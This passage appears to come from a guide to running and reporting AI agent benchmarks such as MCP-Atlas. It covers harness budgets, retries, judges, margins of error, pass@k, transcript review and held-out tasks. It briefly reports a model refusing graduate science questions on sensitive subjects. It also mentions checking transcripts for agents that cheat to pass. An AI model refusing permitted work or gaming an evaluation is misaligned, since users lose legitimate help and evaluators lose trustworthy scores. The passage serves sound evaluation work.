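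| Reasoning effort | The level for each model and the maximum output length | More reasoning costs more and may solve more tasks |
| Refusals | Whether a refusal counts as a failure or goes to another model | Scores in sensitive subjects can fall sharply |
| Judge | The exact model version, its settings and its instructions | A stricter judge lowers scores, and not always equally |

The budget's unit matters as well as its size. A turn is one message from the model, and some models put several tool calls in a turn while others send one. Under a limit of 20 turns, an agent that sends five calls per turn can make 100 calls, while an agent that sends one can make only 20. A limit on calls gives both agents the same number. Bandi and colleagues warn that without a cap on calls, agents might find the right tool by brute force. MCP-Atlas now allows 100 calls, enough to try every tool on an average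 menu six times, so its cap does little to prevent this.

A harness should retry after a time-out or a rate limit, but not after an error that the agent caused, such as a badly formed date, because recovering from that error is part of the task. It should also retry when an LLM judge returns an empty reply, which could otherwise cause a good answer to be marked as a failure. Kamiński and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a model to check newly generated task specifications. The model's provider sometimes returned empty replies under heavy load, and their software first counted these as rejections, so only 417 of 915 specifications (46%) passed. After they changed the software to ask again, 710 of 959 (74%) passed in a later run.

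Refusals can affect scores even more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes tests of Claude Fable 5, which declines some questions on sensitive subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Its average over the tester's whole index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a large effect on one benchmark may barely change an overall score. These questions did not test MCP tools, but MCP-Atlas includes servers for medical papers and clinical trials, where a cautious model might also refuse.

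The builder should also record the MCP version. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), each request now includes everything needed to process it, so a harness written for older servers may need changes.

### What to publish

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers publish scores with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools and sampling settings, so readers end up comparing results from different setups. MCP-Atlas scores have this problem too. According to the *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* page by CodingFleet, a company that sells access to models, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.2% in Anthropic's harness but about 77.8% in a test by Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. Z.AI's own GLM-5.2 scored 77.0% in that test, so Opus led by about 0.8 points. On Scale's leaderboard, Opus has 82.2% and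 GLM-5.2 has 77.8%, a lead of 4.4 points. Z.AI may have run Opus at a lower reasoning effort, but readers can't tell from the scores alone.

Meta ran its own MCP-Atlas comparison in each provider's harness, according to Tenten, a digital agency. Such scores measure the model and harness together. They are useful to a customer who will buy both, but they do not show which model is better at choosing tools.

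Other testers publish more detail about their runs. Vals AI's *Muse Spark 1.2* gives a score with its margin of error (71.88% ± 1.12), the temperature, the output limit, the reasoning effort and the cost per test ($0.70). Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's test of office work with drawings and scans, names the harness and the judge, and gives the turn limit (250) and the judge's reasoning effort.

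Every score also needs a version and a date. On Scale's page for MCP-Atlas, the top pass rate is 83.6% in the summary, 62.3% in the findings and 88.1% in the results, apparently because Scale updated only some of the text. The page still lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, although Scale announced an upgrade in April 2026, so readers cannot tell what the upgrade changed.

The most useful file to publish is the one that lists the verdict on every run. Kamiński and colleagues released the verdicts for all 54,000 runs, with scripts that rebuild the tables from them. Other researchers can then compare two models task by task, or leave out a faulty task and recalculate the scores.

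### The April 2026 revision of MCP-Atlas

Scale's April 2026 revision of MCP-Atlas combined a new judge, retries for temporary errors and a budget of 100 tool calls in place of 20 turns. Four of the rescored models also appear in the original paper by Bandi and colleagues:

| Model | Original score | Revised score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 69.8% | +7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 70.3% | +16.2 |
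| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8% | 59.5% | +15.7 |
| o3 Pro | 43.6% | 44.5% | +0.9 |

Before the revision, Claude Opus 4.5 led Gemini 3 Pro by 8.2 points. Afterwards it trailed by 0.5. The new order means little because half a point is well within chance, but the change from the earlier lead is too large to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 Pro were almost level before the revision and 15 points apart after it.

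Any of the three changes could explain Gemini's larger gain. Gemini may have sent its calls one at a time and run out of turns. It may have met more temporary errors, perhaps because a service was slow on the day of its run. Or the old judge may have marked down correct answers written in its style. The scores give only one total change per model, which isn't enough to separate the three effects. The effects may also depend on one another. For example, a retry does little for an agent that runs out of turns soon afterwards, so retries and a larger budget together might raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

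The models' reasoning settings may also have changed, since the new leaderboard lists Opus 4.5 at "high" effort and Sonnet 4.5 as "thinking", while the original table has no such label for either. If Scale ran the agents again, changes in the live services could also have affected the results.

A builder can separate such causes with only four agent runs per model. The judge needs only the saved answers, so scoring the same answers with the old and new judges isolates the judge's effect without running the agent again. The four runs cover the other two changes: one run has neither change, two have one change each, and one has both. Scoring all four runs with both judges covers all eight combinations.

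An even easier check is to count how many of the failed runs in the old logs reached the turn limit. Gemini 3 Pro failed 459 of the 1,000 tasks under the original rules. If only 40 of those runs had reached the limit, lifting it could have turned at most those 40 into passes, which would explain at most 4 of the 16 points.

### How much of a difference is chance

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of all the tasks its builders could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

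1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5's original score of 62.3% on 1,000 tasks is 1.96 × √(0.623 × 0.377 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. The margin for Claude Sonnet 4's score of 78.95% on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench is about 8 points, so the true rate could be between about 71% and 87%.

The formula assumes that tasks fail independently, which is often false on shared servers. Notion is a required server in 75 MCP-Atlas tasks, so an outage during one model's run could lower that model's score by up to 7.5 points, more than twice the margin of error. To reduce this risk, the builder can run all the models over the same period in a mixed order, and send each server a test call before and after the runs.

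Scale treats models as tied when their margins of error overlap. Its leaderboard as of October 2026 therefore has five models in joint first place: Muse Spark 1.1 (88.1%), Claude Fable 5.1 (87.2%), Claude Opus 5 (85.8%), Qwen3.8 (84.5%) and GLM 5.3 (84.2%). This rule is too cautious, because two scores can differ by more than chance would explain even if their margins overlap.

Since all the models attempt the same tasks, it is better to compare them task by task. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first model passes and c the number that only the second passes. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance if b − c is more than about 1.96 × √(b + c).

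Muse Spark 1.1 failed about 119 tasks and GLM 5.3 about 158, a difference of 39. In the worst case for this test, the two models never failed the same task, so b is 158 and c is 119. Even then, the difference exceeds the required 1.96 × √277, or about 33, so Muse Spark's lead over GLM 5.3 is probably real.

Its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is nine tasks. To rule out chance, the number of tasks that exactly one of the two models passed (b + c) would have to be 21 or less, which would mean that both models failed at least 113 of the same tasks. That is unlikely for models from different companies, so the top two are effectively tied. Scale could settle the question by publishing whether each model passed each task.

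### Several attempts at each task

Besides pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, builders can report pass@k, the chance that at least one does. For a single task on which each attempt has a chance p of success:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3). Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent. For example, pass@k suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep one, while pass^k suits a club that lets an agent book halls unsupervised.

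Ruby on Rails (2026), a web-programming project, ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks, or 63 runs in total. The agent passed 58 runs (92%) and solved 20 tasks at least once, so its pass@3 was 95%. The task it never solved accounts for three of the five failed runs. The other two failures fell on one or two tasks, so the agent solved 18 or 19 tasks every time, for a pass^3 of 86% or 90%.

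In DynamicMCPBench, the best agent, Qwen3.7 Max, passed 58.9% of individual attempts and solved 51.2% of the tasks in all three attempts. If the agent had the same 58.9% chance of passing every task, it would have solved only 0.589³, or 20%, in all three. Success therefore depends largely on the task, and the agent solves many tasks almost every time and others almost never.

If the 58.9% is an average over the three attempts, the two figures also limit how many tasks could have had mixed results. In 300 attempts at 100 tasks, the agent would succeed about 177 times. About 154 of these successes would come from the 51 tasks it always solved, and the other 23 from between 12 and 23 tasks that it solved once or twice. This puts pass@3 between about 63% and 74%, so the agent failed all three attempts on at least a quarter of the tasks. Live servers would probably produce more mixed results,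 because here every attempt used the same recorded responses.

The choice of measure can affect the ranking. Kimi K2.6 passed 51.4% of single attempts and Gemma 4 31B passed 45.3%, but on pass^3 Gemma scored 42.5% and Kimi 40.7%. The pass^3 gap is within the margin of error, so Gemma may not be more dependable, but Kimi has no clear lead on that measure.

Repeating tasks is a poor way to make an average score more precise, because a repeat mostly gives the same result. For Qwen3.7 Max, one attempt at each of 750 tasks gives a margin of error of 3.5 points. Two more attempts at every task, for a total of 2,250 runs, would reduce it only to between 3.1 and 3.3 points. Running 2,250 different tasks once each would reduce it to 2 points. A builder with a limited budget can run every task once and repeat a random subset to measure consistency.

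### Which transcripts to read

Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has looked into the benchmark and read some of its transcripts. Nobody can read all of them in a large test, so the builder needs a rule for choosing. With time for 200, one reasonable division is:

| Group | Transcripts | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that no model solved | 40 | Is the task broken? |
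| Surprising passes | 30 | Did the agent guess, remember or cheat? |
| Scores near the pass mark | 30 | Did the judge mark the deciding claim correctly? |
| Random passes | 60 | How often is a pass wrong? |
| Random failures | 40 | How often is a failure wrong? |

Broken tasks tend to be among the unsolved ones, but DynamicMCPBench has about 230 unsolved tasks, which is still too many to read. The builder can start with the tasks where several models gave the same "wrong" answer. Independent agents seldom make identical mistakes, so the answer key may be at fault.

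A program can search the logs for surprising passes, such as runs that made no tool call, runs that never reached a required server, and runs in which a weak model passed a task that all the strong ones failed. DynamicMCPBench has an obvious one to check. Of the 1,905 attempts in which the agent lacked a tool it needed, one succeeded. The agent may have found a route that the builders overlooked, or the scorer may have been too lenient.

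Half a mark can decide the result of a run near the pass mark. In a five-claim task, for example, it is the difference between failing at 0.7 and passing at 0.8. The person reading the transcript should mark the claims before seeing the judge's marks.

Only the random groups can give error rates, because the builder picked the others for being suspicious. Suppose a reader finds no bad passes among 60 randomly chosen passes. If the true rate of bad passes were 5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%. The builder can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5%. With one bad pass in the 60, that limit rises to about 7.7%. Lowering the limit to 1% would require checking about 300 passes and finding no bad ones.

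This limit applies only to the runs the builder sampled from. Sixty passes spread over 12 models leave five per model, far too few to show that the scorer treats each model fairly. The limit also holds only if the reader notices every bad pass. If the reader catches only four out of five, the limit can be no lower than about 6%.

The sample of failures gives a rougher estimate. If 10 of the 40 turn out to be good runs, the estimated rate of false failures is 25%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the scorer needs work, but not precise enough to use for correcting the scores.

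People checking the transcripts should not know which model produced each one or whether it passed. Having a second person check part of the sample would show how much the results depend on one person's judgment.

### Held-out tasks

Once a builder publishes tasks, their answers can end up in a model's training data. Scale therefore published 500 of the MCP-Atlas tasks and kept the other 500 private. For 20 models it gives both the overall score and the score on the public half. Since the halves are equal in size, the private score is twice the overall score minus the public one:

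| Model | Public half | Private half | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.4% | 82.0% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4% | 71.2% | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 65.8% | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.4% | 66.2% | 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.0% | 64.8% | −0.8 |
| o3 Pro | 48.8% | 40.2% | 8.6 |

Of the 20 models, 19 did better on the public half, and the average difference across all 20 was 5.6 points. The public half is probably just easier, even though Scale designed it to be representative. The difference doesn't seem to come from developers training on the public tasks, because the four models in the original paper were finished before the public release and have a larger average difference (6.6 points) than the other 16 (5.3 points).

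If answers had leaked, a newer model's difference should be clearly larger than those of the older models, and none is. The largest, for GPT-5.4, is 3 points above the older models' average, which could easily be chance.

Anyone who runs only the public half should expect a score about 3 points higher than Scale's overall figure, and should compare it with the public column instead. A builder can avoid this gap by running several models before the release, grouping the tasks by difficulty and splitting each group at random between the two halves.

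Private tasks also have drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check them for mistakes and have to rely on the builder to run new models. The tasks are also not entirely secret, because every run sends the prompts to the model's provider. A builder can ask providers not to keep the prompts, and can replace some of the tasks each year.

### Saturation and replacement

Muse Spark 1.1 led the MCP-Atlas leaderboard when Meta launched it in July 2026, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Its 88.1% was still the highest score in October, though the list did not include GPT-6 Astra. The two best models in the original paper score about 70% under the same rules, so the best models' failure rate has fallen from about 30% to 12%.

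The room for improvement may be smaller than 12 points. Anthropic considers a test saturated when an agent passes every solvable task, and some of the 119 tasks that Muse Spark 1.1 failed may be faulty. If half of them have wrong claims or dead servers, the highest achievable score is about 94%. That would leave only about 6 points for improvement, with a margin of error of 2 points on each score.

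A benchmark can stay useful for longer if it separates easy criteria from hard ones. Google DeepMind's MKA has an average of about 70 criteria per task, divided into "Regression" checks, which models should pass, and harder "Climb" checks. The main score uses only the Climb checks, and the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 57%. An MCP benchmark could divide and score its claims in the same way. Leaving the easy claims out of the main score makes the differences between models easier to see, but it adds no information about those differences, because the models still differ on the same claims.

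The benchmark needs harder tasks to provide new information. The results of DynamicMCPBench suggest adding tasks that require long chains of tools and tasks in which the agent must search for its tools. Each new task needs a reference solution to show that it can be solved, because a faulty task also looks hard.

The extended test needs a new version number, and its scores should be reported as a separate series. Keeping some old tasks and running several older models on the new version lets readers relate scores on the two versions.

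The old version is no longer suitable for ranking models when a task-by-task comparison can't separate the leaders, or when flaws in the benchmark cause most of the best model's failures. The old tasks can then serve as a regression test. Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on this kind of test and treats a drop as a sign that something has broken. The old tasks can also still show differences in cost and speed. In the Ruby on Rails test, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both passed 58 of 63 runs, but Fable cost $75 and took a median of 5.4 minutes per run, compared with $120 and 9.7 minutes for Opus.
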